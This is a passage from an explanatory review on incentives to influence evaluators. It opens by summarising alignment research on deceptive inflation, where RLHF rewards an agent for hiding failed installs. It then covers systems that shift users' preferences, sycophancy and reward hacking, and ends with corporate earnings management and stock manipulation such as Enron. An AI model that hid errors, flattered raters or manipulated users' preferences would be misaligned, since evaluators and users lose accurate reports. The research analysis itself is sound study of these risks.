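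The *overestimation error* is *G*obs − *G* when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The *underestimation error* is *G* − *G*obs when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* raises both the average overestimation error and the observed score.
- *Overjustification* lowers the average underestimation error, but also lowers the true score.

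Overjustification means giving up too much to prove one's worth. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan next steps.

Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal for the observed score but not the true one with a policy that is optimal for the true score but not the observed one. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because a policy's observed score equals its true score plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. A policy with a higher observed score but a lower true score than another must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

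In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts a further *r*. If CUDA does not appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Suppose *r* is 1, the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely.

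| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

A failure shown in the log gives a total of −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator values the silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. To prevent it, the evaluator must put the probability that a silent log hides a failure above 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83 percent here.

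An evaluator's suspicion can also distort training. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a true score of 1, but the evaluator would value the silent log at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging averages −2.5, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification.

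The problem disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly which policy the agent follows. In Stein's model, investors know only what managers usually do, so the incentive remains.

Developers who know how the evaluator interprets each log can try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four cases. The correction led to the best policy in three, once by luck, and failed in the case shown in the table. In that case, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so developers cannot tell from the feedback how the evaluator values each of the two outcomes.

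Real evaluators' beliefs are also harder to determine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which priming people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. According to *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), developers can model evaluators' beliefs only when they know the correct answers or can measure those beliefs, which limits the method's use in open-ended tasks.

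Lang and colleagues also don't let their agent tell the evaluator what it has done, which real chatbots do all the time. An AI system that manages someone's savings, for example, could simply report that the savings are growing. The agent in their model can only hide evidence, so the model may understate the opportunities for influence.

### When the evaluator's standards can change

Lang's evaluator may be wrong about what happened but always wants the same things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose wants can change. In its *dynamic-reward decision process*, each step involves a state of the world and the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward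 function, so the same event can get a different rating depending on the person's cognitive state when they judge it.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates them at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that always shows them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps. The best policy for a system trained to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step is therefore to convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

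Counting only Bob's final judgment also causes a problem. It rewards the agent for converting him, even over a single step, because he approves of the conversion afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual RLHF for chatbots resembles this, since raters judge a response after it could have influenced them. The comparison is loose and depends on simplifying assumptions, but it fits sycophancy, where a flattering response can sway the person who rates it.

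If only Bob's initial standards count and he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Optimizing for a person's initial standards doesn't always preserve them, however. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that optimizes for his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, and he then rates every step at −10.

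Nobody in these examples misreports anything, so Bob's ratings are sincere both before and after he changes. The earlier definition of influence is hard to apply because he comes to disagree with his earlier self about what the underlying value is. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

The mathematics can't determine which version of Bob's preferences should count. If the example involved physiotherapy exercises that Bob hates until he gets used to them, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would want the system to influence him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as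 highly as inaction, which in Bob's case means the system does nothing.

They measure influence against how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. That baseline is clear enough for Bob but hard to define for someone who already uses such systems every day.

### Reading an incentive from a diagram

A causal influence diagram lets a designer look for an incentive to influence the evaluator before choosing any numbers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws the agent's decision as a rectangle, its reward as an octagon and everything else as circles. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent knows the value of the item the arrow comes from when it chooses.

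They define an incentive to control something as follows. Compare the highest expected reward the agent can get from its decision alone with the highest it could get if it could also set that thing directly. If the second figure is higher, the agent has an incentive to control it. To check the evaluator's belief, a designer would:

1. Draw the diagram, including the belief.
2. Delete any arrow into the decision from a fact that can't help the agent choose.
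3. Look for a path of arrows from the belief to the reward. If there is none, no choice of numbers can create an incentive to control the belief.
4. If there is one, check for a path from the decision to the belief. If that exists too, the agent may be able to use its decision to control the belief.

If developers reward a chatbot based on users' approval, the diagram contains the path answer → belief → reward, so the incentive is possible. If a program instead sets the reward by comparing the answer with a stored solution, and the user's belief affects nothing else, the diagram doesn't contain that path.

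Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a system that answers questions about the future. Its answer affects its reward by changing the world, so it may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. One proposed remedy is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system earns a reward for accuracy. The system therefore can't increase its reward by influencing people who read its answer. Path-specific objectives, which a later section covers, also cut particular routes to the reward.

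A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, since the diagram looks the same whether influencing the evaluator raises the score more or less than doing the work. The method also relies on the designer to draw every relevant arrow. Everitt and colleagues prove the result for a single decision, whereas a chatbot may make many decisions during one conversation.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use these diagrams to ask whether accurate feedback is enough to make a model honest. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. Developers can't observe some of the facts they might ask about, so their feedback can't depend directly on those facts. An honest model reports its own beliefs, but another model might predict which answer the evaluators would accept. If the evaluators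 are always right during training, the two models give equally good answers and receive the same reward.

Suppose the station's wind gauge later jams at zero on a windy day and only the model detects the fault. An honest model reports wind, while a model that reports what the evaluators believe says it is calm, because they trust the gauge. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback during training is perfect. They do not show that training usually produces the other kind of model, and they find conditions under which correct feedback does reward honest answers.

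### Assumptions, and training that stops short of the optimum

The four approaches hold different things fixed, so a result from one may not carry over to another.

| Approach | What the agent can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Performative prediction (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) | How people behave, and so the data | How people respond to any given model |
| Partial observation (Lang and colleagues) | What the evaluator sees | The evaluator's standards and way of interpreting evidence |
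| Dynamic rewards (Carroll and colleagues) | The person's standards | How actions change those standards |
| Causal influence diagrams (Everitt and colleagues) | Anything that depends on its decision | Which things affect which |

Most of the results concern optimal behaviour, which real training may not reach. Carroll and colleagues count an incentive for influence only if every optimal policy influences the person. Everitt and colleagues likewise compare the highest rewards an agent could achieve. A system that never tries hiding an error during training is never rewarded for doing so, and may remain honest despite the incentive. A badly trained system may also mislead people even without an incentive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the diagram method descriptive and adds that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

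The theorem of Lang and colleagues compares two optimal policies, but the arithmetic behind it holds for any two policies. So if a half-trained model looks better than its predecessor but is worse, it must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the predecessor. How often imperfect training produces such a model is an open question.

The convergence result for performative prediction requires the error to be a convex function of the model's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite later work that relaxes this condition by measuring how people respond to changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

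In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) allow for an agent that only partly pursues its score. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and it weights each one by λ times the evaluator's weight plus (1 − λ) times the designer's. At λ = 0 it does what the designer wants, and at λ = 1 it pursues only the score.

Suppose a designer values a chatbot's accuracy twice as much as pleasing users, while the reward model gives pleasing users twice the weight of accuracy. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the designer would want 80 percent of the effort spent on accuracy. The agent spends 75 percent on accuracy at λ = 0.1, 50 percent at λ = 0.5 and 20 percent at λ = 1. Sycophancy can therefore appear well before λ reaches 1, where the agent optimizes only for approval.

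Wang and Huang prove that the agent's choice is worse than the designer's ideal whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation misses at least one quality. They therefore describe reward hacking as inevitable, but the loss approaches zero as λ does. They also claim that the agent puts too much effort into any quality that the evaluator weights more heavily than the designer does. This is not always true, because a fixed budget can force the agent to neglect one such quality for another that the evaluator overweights even more. They suggest estimating λ for a real system by comparing its behaviour with and without evaluation.

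## Earnings management in executive surveys and company accounts

Earnings management is the use of accounting choices or business decisions to make reported profit look better or smoother. Stein's model explains why managers might do this at their companies' expense, but it doesn't show that they do. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) looked for evidence by asking managers.

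### What executives say they would do

In late 2003, 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), completed the survey, and another 20 gave interviews. The results below come mainly from the 312 who worked for listed companies. Asked how much value their company would sacrifice to avoid a bumpy earnings path, 78 percent said it would sacrifice some (52 percent a small amount, 24 percent a moderate amount and 2 percent a large amount), and 22 percent said none.

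Another question described a company about to miss its earnings target for the quarter. About 80 percent of executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8 percent would change accounting assumptions, such as those behind pension costs.

Executives had this preference even though changing an accounting assumption takes nothing away from the business. One CFO explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. The timing probably mattered too, since the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were recent and a new law required executives to certify their accounts. *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions* (Berenson, 2004) quotes Harvey as saying that executives were "extremely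 risk-averse when it comes to doing anything with accounting" but felt fine about sacrificing long-term value. Stricter policing of the accounts may therefore have pushed some managers towards a more wasteful way of reaching the same earnings figure.

A third question comes closer to measuring the effect of a target. Executives were asked to suppose that their company had a 12 percent cost of capital and had found a project that would return 16 percent at the same risk. The project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected earnings of 1.90 dollars a share. The executives estimated how likely their company would be to go ahead.

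| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, but its chance of approval falls by 21 percentage points when it would make the company miss the forecast. That drop measures the forecast's effect better than the 41 percent chance of rejection in the second row, because some companies would have rejected the project anyway.

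The last row surprised Graham and colleagues. Most executives did not reason that a company that is going to miss its target by 50 cents has already lost the benefit of hitting it and might as well take a good project. Every cent of earnings seems to matter to them, as it does to Stein's managers.

### Why a small miss is so costly

In the survey, 86 percent of executives said that meeting earnings targets builds credibility with investors, 82 percent said it supports the share price, and 77 percent said it helps the management team's reputation. Only 40 percent mentioned employees' bonuses.

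In the interviews, several CFOs described something very close to signal jamming. They said investors assume any well-run company can find an extra cent or two, so they suspect a company that misses by a cent has used up its reserves. One CFO compared a miss to seeing one cockroach, which leads people to assume there are hundreds more behind the walls. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees thought every company would or should take steps to hit its target, provided it stayed within the accounting rules and did not sacrifice too much.

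One company unexpectedly gained 400 million dollars when it sold a business. Instead of reporting the gain at once, it bought financial contracts that turned it into 40 million dollars of income in each of the next 10 quarters. The contracts cost money and did not make the company's operations steadier. Of the executives surveyed, 97 percent preferred smooth earnings even with the same cash coming in, but only 24 percent said that smoothing clarified a company's true performance.

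Managers also try to lower the forecasts their earnings are measured against. About 81 percent of the companies gave analysts at least a little guidance about future earnings, and most of the CFOs interviewed said they guided analysts to a figure below their internal target. This makes the company more likely to beat the forecast without any cuts to the business. When asked why analysts don't learn to correct for this, CFOs said that analysts are embarrassed when a company falls short of their predictions. Analysts therefore have their own reason to accept a low target, much like the authorities in Goodhart's remark who prefer not to notice manipulation.

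### How many companies misrepresent their earnings

Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2012), in *Earnings Quality*, tried to measure the accounting side of the problem. They surveyed CFOs in late 2011, and 169 of the replies came from listed companies. To make candour easier, they asked what percentage of other companies, in any given year, use the discretion that accounting rules allow to report earnings that misrepresent the business.

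The average answer was 18 percent. The CFOs thought such a company typically misrepresents about 10 cents of each dollar of earnings. They also thought about 60 percent of these companies overstate their earnings and the rest understate them. Understating profit in a good year can be useful because it leaves the company some profit to report in a bad one.

If a fifth of companies misstate their earnings by a tenth, and those companies are of typical size, the misstatements add up to 2 percent of all earnings. Overstatements and understatements would partly cancel, leaving net inflation of about 0.4 percent. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2016) call the 10 percent figure large in *The misrepresentation of earnings*, whereas their earlier paper calls the economy-wide total relatively modest. Both descriptions are fair, because the error is much bigger for an investor in one of these companies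 than for an investor who owns the whole market.

About 94 percent of the CFOs said that companies misrepresent earnings to influence the share price, 93 percent cited outside pressure to hit targets, and 89 percent cited executives' pay. In the first survey, only 40 percent mentioned bonuses at their own companies. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but executives may find it easier to see a selfish motive in someone else.

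### What these answers are worth

CFOs have to guess what other companies do, and these CFOs said that outsiders find earnings management hard to detect. One described an adjustment to an expense for executives' share awards that added a penny a share to earnings. The CFO considered the adjustment appropriate but thought an outsider would probably never have seen it. The CFOs' guesses at the share of companies that misrepresent earnings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, almost as large as the average. CFOs of private companies put the share at 30 percent.

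Only about 10 percent of the people invited responded to the survey in 2003 and 5 percent in 2011, although many of the 2011 invitations probably went unread. Graham and colleagues found no important differences between early and late replies, which is weak evidence that the executives who never replied would have answered similarly.

The 2003 answers concern hypothetical choices, and nobody put a dollar amount on a "small sacrifice", so they give little indication of the total cost. They are still good evidence that executives regard such sacrifices as normal, because embarrassment would lead executives to understate their willingness to make them. Most executives also thought the sacrifice was the right choice, given the market's severe reaction to a missed earnings target.

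### The missing small losses

Company accounts can be checked for earnings management without relying on anyone to be candid. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (1997), David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev divided companies' annual earnings by their market value at the start of the year and counted how many results fell into each narrow range. Without earnings management, they expected the counts to change smoothly from one range to the next. They found fewer small losses and more small profits than that pattern would predict. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of companies heading for a small loss managed their earnings to report a profit.

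The test compares the number of companies in one range with the average of the numbers in the two neighbouring ranges. Suppose 300 companies report losses of 1 to 2 percent of their market value, and 600 report profits of 0 to 1 percent. We would expect about 450 to report losses of 0 to 1 percent. If only 250 do, about 200 small losses are missing.

Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton objected in 2005 that researchers can create such a gap by the way they handle the data, for example by dividing earnings by share price. Suppose one company earns a cent a share and another loses a cent. Investors tend to pay less for companies that lose money, so say the first share costs 10 dollars and the second 1 dollar. Dividing by the price turns the profit into 0.1 percent and the loss into −1 percent, which puts the loss ten times as far from zero as the profit.

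Sampling can have a similar effect. A researcher who divides earnings by the share price at the start of the year must leave out companies without a recorded price for that date. If those companies make small losses more often than small profits, leaving them out creates a gap just below zero.

John Jacob and Bjorn Jorgensen tested this in 2007 by comparing companies' profits for their official financial years with totals for other runs of four consecutive quarters. Scaling and sampling should affect both totals in much the same way, but managers have a special reason to keep the official year above zero. Jacob and Jorgensen found evidence that companies do manage the official year's earnings to avoid losses. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, also cites later work by Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk as showing that the gap is robust. The objection is a good reason to distrust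 precise estimates such as 30 to 44 percent, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A similar gap appears around analysts' forecasts. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, examined about 27,000 annual results from 2,200 US companies. About 6 percent of the results matched the forecast or beat it by up to 0.05 percent of the company's assets, while fewer than 2 percent missed it by up to the same amount.

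Managers can produce this second gap by persuading analysts to lower their forecasts, without changing the business or its accounts. Errico and colleagues used forecasts made about a year ahead, so last-minute guidance can't explain the gap, but low guidance given at the start of that period could. The gap is therefore strong evidence that managers care about meeting forecasts, but weaker evidence of how they do it.

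### News in the months when a CEO can sell

To test whether managers act on a desire for a high share price, researchers need something that strengthens that desire for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. A CEO who sells shares after a run of good news may just be reacting to the news.

Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2014), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, used the dates on which CEOs' shares and options vest, when the CEO becomes free to sell the shares or exercise the options. Boards set these dates when they grant the equity, on average three years earlier, and could hardly have known which month would bring good news. CEOs often sell soon after vesting, and they were 23 percent more likely to sell shares in a month when some of their stock vested. Vesting is therefore like an increase in π, the fraction of shares that Stein's manager sells, on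 a date that the board chose years before.

In the 2018 published version of the study, CEOs release 20 percent more discretionary news in months when their equity is due to vest. Discretionary news is news whose timing the CEO can largely control, such as product announcements and conference appearances. Only positive news increases. CEOs also release less news in the month before and the month after, which suggests that they are shifting it into the vesting month. Announcements that they can't easily move, such as quarterly earnings, do not become more common. In the 2014 working paper, the increase was only 5 percent relative to the month before, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

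The price rise is temporary. In the working paper, a discretionary news release in a vesting month brought an abnormal return of 0.28 percent after 16 days, but only 0.14 percent after 31 days. The typical CEO started selling 5 days after the release. On an average vesting package of 5.18 million dollars, a 0.28 percent rise is worth about 14,500 dollars.

Edmans and colleagues accept that this is tiny compared with the company's value, and they do not claim to have found a major conflict between CEOs and shareholders. The harm falls mostly on people who traded or made other decisions before the news came out. Their study provides unusually clean evidence of motive, but it concerns a form of influence in which the news may be true and the business loses nothing. They also cite a study by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen of a form that costs the company more. In that study, newly vesting equity was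 associated with lower investment and a greater chance of narrowly beating forecasts.

### Research cuts at companies that just meet forecasts

Terry compared US companies that just met analysts' forecasts with those that just missed. At the companies that just met forecasts, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less, and selling and administrative spending, which includes advertising, grew 3.5 points less. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference.

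US accounting rules help explain this pattern. A company must subtract research spending from its profit immediately, but it spreads the cost of a building over many years. Cancelling a building therefore adds little to this year's profit, so a manager who needs slightly more profit has good reason to cut research instead.

Some of the apparent cuts could be relabelled expenses, so Terry also looked at patents. Growth in new patents was 23 percentage points lower over the following four years at the companies that just met forecasts, which suggests that they really did less research. CEOs and CFOs at these companies received 3.6 percent more in total pay and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, against an average departure rate of 12.3 percent.

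As Terry stresses, none of these differences measures the causal effect of meeting a forecast. Managers partly choose whether their company meets it, and a company with strong prospects can more easily absorb a spending cut made to get there. The comparison is therefore good for detecting the behaviour but not for measuring the harm it does.

### Does the pressure do harm?

To estimate the cost, Terry built a model in which boards have a good reason to tolerate pressure from forecasts. Managers in the model want to spend too much on research because it brings them prestige and a bigger company. Suppose a manager gets a private benefit φ from each dollar of research and so treats the dollar as costing only 1 − φ. The board imposes a penalty θ for missing the forecast, and an extra dollar of research raises the probability of a miss by *f*. The dollar now costs the manager 1 − φ + θ*f*. If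 the board sets θ equal to φ/*f*, the cost returns to 1 and the manager chooses the amount of research that is best for the company.

Terry estimates φ at about 0.09. If an extra $1 million of research raised the chance of a miss by 3 percentage points, the right penalty would be one the manager dislikes as much as a $3 million fall in the company's value.

In the full model, managers know about some random items in their accounts that analysts can't see, so they can tell when earnings will be close to the forecast, and they then cut good research to beat it. After fitting this model to US data, Terry finds that the pressure to meet forecasts raises the value of the average company by about 1 percent but lowers social welfare by about 1 percent. It also slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Companies' interests differ from society's because other companies learn from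 their research and consumers gain more from new products than they pay for them.

In the model, boards choose the amount of pressure that maximises the company's value, and they could choose none, so pressure can't make the average company worth less. The data therefore determine only the size of the gain, not its sign. Someone who thinks that managers invest too little to begin with, as Stein's managers do, has no reason to accept that companies gain at all. Terry also warns against inferring how much harm pressure does from the size of the gap around forecasts, because the gap partly reflects how easily managers can evade the pressure.

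Errico and colleagues apply the same approach to prices. Companies that just met forecasts increased their markups (prices relative to costs) by 1.4 percentage points more than companies that just missed. In their model, managers charge too little in order to build a large customer base, and pressure to meet forecasts leads them to charge more. Consumers pay slightly higher prices but receive the extra profits as shareholders, and their lifetime welfare rises by 1.2 percent.

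This is almost exactly the opposite of Terry's result. The two estimates do not strictly contradict each other, since one model is about research and the other about prices, but neither model includes the other's effect. It is therefore unclear whether the pressure harms society overall. The answer may depend mainly on which kind of spending managers cut.

### When a research cut is an honest signal

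Cutting research to hit a target can also give investors accurate information. In *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, a working paper revised in June 2026, Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022) consider a company whose share price has fallen. The manager knows whether the damage is temporary, but investors don't, and they have little reason to take the manager's word for it.

For example, suppose analysts expect earnings of 10. A company with temporary trouble would earn 9, but it can reach 10 by cutting 1 from research, at a long-run cost of 1.5. A company with lasting damage would earn only 6, so it would have to cut 4, including some of its best projects, at a long-run cost of 8. If convincing investors is worth 5 to either manager, only the manager with temporary trouble makes the cut. Investors who see earnings of 10 can then correctly conclude that the trouble is temporary.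 A company that would earn 12 doesn't need to cut anything.

The cut is still influence, and it destroys 1.5 of value. But unlike the borrowing in Stein's model, it makes the price more accurate.

Aghamolla and colleagues tested the idea using a mutual fund scandal. In September 2003, US regulators began investigating several groups of funds for illegal trading. Investors withdrew their money, which put the funds under pressure to sell shares in companies unconnected to the scandal. If these funds held many of a company's shares, a fall in its share price was more likely to be temporary.

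Companies with high exposure to the funds were 25 percentage points more likely to meet or narrowly beat forecasts while cutting research, a large difference given that the average rate for the whole sample was 11 percent. The pattern did not extend to companies that beat forecasts by more than three cents, which fits the idea that a strong company does not need the signal.

Investors responded more favourably to earnings announcements when highly exposed companies hit their forecasts by cutting research, but not when less exposed companies did so. Over the next three years, the highly exposed companies' shares also outperformed those of similar companies whose troubles were more likely to be permanent. This supports the claim that the signal was truthful. It is weaker evidence that the cuts were worthwhile, because a price that fell when funds sold shares might have recovered without them.

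The same cut in research spending can also reflect both honest signalling and short-termism. Aghamolla and colleagues found that exposure to the scandal had a stronger effect when investors put more short-term pressure on managers. An outsider who sees a company cut research and hit its forecast therefore can't easily tell how much of the cut was honest signalling.

### Where surveys and accounts agree and clash

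The surveys and company accounts agree most on how companies manage earnings. Executives said they would cut spending before changing their accounting, and research spending does grow more slowly at companies that narrowly meet forecasts. Aghamolla and colleagues also found no sign that companies exposed to the scandal relied on accounting adjustments. Executives' fears of missing a forecast look realistic too, given how pay and job security differ between those who meet one and those who miss it.

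Executive surveys and statistical studies of company accounts give very different estimates of how much companies manipulate their earnings. Researchers often use statistical models to estimate which accounting adjustments are discretionary. Dichev and colleagues calculate that these estimates typically amount to between 50 and 200 percent of earnings, while CFOs suggested 10 percent for companies that misrepresent their earnings. The comparison is rough, and CFOs may guess low, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 5 to 20 times. The models probably count a lot of ordinary business variation as manipulation.

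The remaining disagreement is about whether companies lose value. A company that rejected the profitable project in the 2003 survey to meet a forecast would have given up value, which counts against the idea that pressure only stops managers from wasting money. Edmans, Fang and Huang's 2022 study, which Aghamolla and colleagues cite, also found modest long-run losses from investment cuts that managers made to support the share price.

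Terry's full model allows for such losses, but the companies in it save more by avoiding excessive research than they lose by giving up good projects. The surveys can't show whether this is true of real companies, because their questions covered good projects that executives might reject under pressure, not bad projects that pressure had stopped.

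## Stock-price manipulation and fraud in enforcement records

Most of what executives described in the surveys was legal. When a regulator catches a company breaking the law to raise its share price, investigators can read internal documents and question witnesses, so their files can hold far more detail than the company's accounts.

### Three ways to move a share price

Financial economists usually divide manipulation into three types, following Allen and Gale's *Stock Price Manipulation* (1992). *Information-based* manipulation means spreading false or misleading news, such as an invented contract. *Action-based* manipulation means changing the business itself to profit from the effect on the share price. An executive might sell the company's shares short, which is a bet that they will fall, then close a factory, buy the shares back at the lower price and reopen the factory. *Trade-based*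 manipulation consists only of buying and selling. Allen and Gale note that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 restricted the first two types in the US by banning the release of false information about a company and stopping managers from selling their own company's shares short.

Managers can use all three types of manipulation on their own company's share price. Information is the obvious choice because investors rely on the company for much of what they know about it. Managers can also use actions. Asia Asset Management's *What is market manipulation?* counts any action that affects the perceived value of the shares, which is broad enough to include the hidden borrowing in Stein's model, although that borrowing may be legal. Trading is harder because someone has to put up the money to buy shares or arrange sham sales.

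Allen and Gale showed that a large buyer can profit from manipulating a stock's price through trading if other investors can't tell whether the buyer has good information, even though the buyer pushes the price up while buying and down again while selling. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) extended this model to include investors who look for clues in prices, trading volume and rumours.

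Suppose a share has a 20 percent chance of being worth 20 dollars and will otherwise be worth 10, so it trades at 12. An insider who knows it is worth 20 always buys, while one who knows it is worth 10 buys a quarter of the time to mislead others and otherwise does nothing. Half of all insider purchases are then honest, so a share that an insider has just bought is worth 15 on average. If nine investors compete to follow the insider, Aggarwal and Wu's formulas imply that the manipulator buys at 13.35 and sells at 14.70, before the share falls to 10.

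Buying is reasonable for the nine investors, since they pay 14.70 for a share worth 15 on average. With only one such investor, the manipulator would gain 0.75 a share instead of 1.35. More people searching for information can therefore make manipulation more profitable.

The scheme depends on honest insiders in two ways. First, some insiders with bad news must not buy, because otherwise investors would learn nothing from a purchase and the price would not move. Second, some honest insiders must sell early, perhaps because holding the shares is costly. If they all waited for 20 dollars, an early sale would expose the manipulator.

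### What 142 US cases have in common

Aggarwal and Wu searched the US Securities and Exchange Commission's litigation releases from January 1990 to October 2001 and found 142 cases of stock manipulation. The manipulators were trying to raise the price in at least 84.5 percent of these cases and to lower it in fewer than 1 percent.

Brokers took part in 64 percent of the cases, company executives or directors in 48 percent, and large shareholders in 32 percent. Many cases involved several of these groups. This fits the model, in which manipulators must be people who might plausibly know something about the company. Manipulators spread rumours in 56 percent of cases, and in 40 percent they used methods such as trading between accounts they controlled, which makes a share look popular.

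WAMEX Holdings was a New York company that said it would run an electronic system for trading stocks. According to the SEC, its chief executive and others announced about $6.9 million in funding when the company had received only a fraction of that, and a stock promoter directed trades through accounts in other people's names. The share price rose from $1.375 to a high of $22 between December 1999 and June 2000, and the group made more than $24 million by selling shares.

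About 48 percent of the 142 cases involved shares traded over the counter, mostly in small companies that had to disclose little. The three main US markets accounted for 17 percent, including only three cases on the New York Stock Exchange. Company size may not fully explain this difference, because Nasdaq's separate market for small companies, which had stricter disclosure rules, had only two cases. These counts don't show how likely manipulation was on each market, because they don't account for how many companies each one listed.

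Aggarwal and Wu had complete price data for 51 stocks. The average return was 221 percent from the period before the manipulation to its first half, and 174 percent from the first half to the second. Prices fell by an average of 27 percent in the following year. Daily turnover rose from 0.8 percent of a company's shares in the year before the manipulation to 3.9 percent during it, and was still 3.7 percent in the year after.

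They estimate the manipulators' return at 174 percent, but this is a rough guess because they did not know when the manipulators traded. They assumed that the manipulators bought in the first half of each scheme and sold in the second. Contrary to their model, prices a year later were still higher than before the manipulation began. They suggest that a year may be too short for the truth to come out fully.

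### Enron's share price

Enron, the energy company in Jensen's example of an overvalued firm, managed its reported earnings with investors in mind. The SEC alleged that its executives wanted earnings to grow by about 15 to 20 percent every year and to always meet or beat analysts' forecasts. They set each business unit's targets by working backwards from the earnings per share they wanted to report. When a unit could not earn enough, they made up the difference through fraud.

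Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's chief operating officer and then chief executive, routinely led the company's presentations and calls with analysts about its performance, according to the Department of Justice. In a later complaint, the SEC alleged that he and others used reserves in the energy-trading business to manipulate earnings, changed how Enron reported its divisions to hide losses in retail energy, and misused special purpose entities, which are separate companies set up for a particular transaction.

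Enron's broadband division is the clearest example of executives changing investors' beliefs. In April 1999, Enron announced that it had built an advanced network for delivering video and data, and it made the network a major focus of its analyst conference on 20 January 2000. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Enron's share price jumped 30 percent that day, and that Skilling once told investors the division alone was worth 40 dollars a share. The division never made a profit. The SEC alleged that the network did not work as claimed, that five broadband executives knew this when they sold their Enron shares, and that one of them, Joseph Hirko, made 53 million dollars in unlawful profits.

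Enron also used its own shares to back hedges, which are contracts meant to cover losses on an investment. Suppose a company owns an investment worth 100 million dollars. It sets up a separate entity that promises to cover any loss, and gives that entity 100 million dollars' worth of the company's shares to pay with. If the investment falls to 40 million while the share price holds, the entity can cover the loss of 60 million and the company reports none. If the share price has also fallen by three quarters, the entity can cover only 25 million, and the company has to report the other 35 million as a loss. So while its share price stays high, the company can hide losses that would have lowered the price.

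Enron's share price and reported earnings also helped it raise money. According to the SEC, it raised about $5 billion from public debt and equity markets between 1997 and 2001, while its executives were allegedly deceiving lenders and rating agencies about its debts. Keynes argued that high share prices make real investment cheaper, and Enron put some of its investment into a broadband business that drained cash. The share price fell from more than $80 to less than $1 in under a year, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

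The SEC's complaints contain allegations, not findings by a court, but a jury convicted Skilling of fraud in 2006.

### From ".com" to AI

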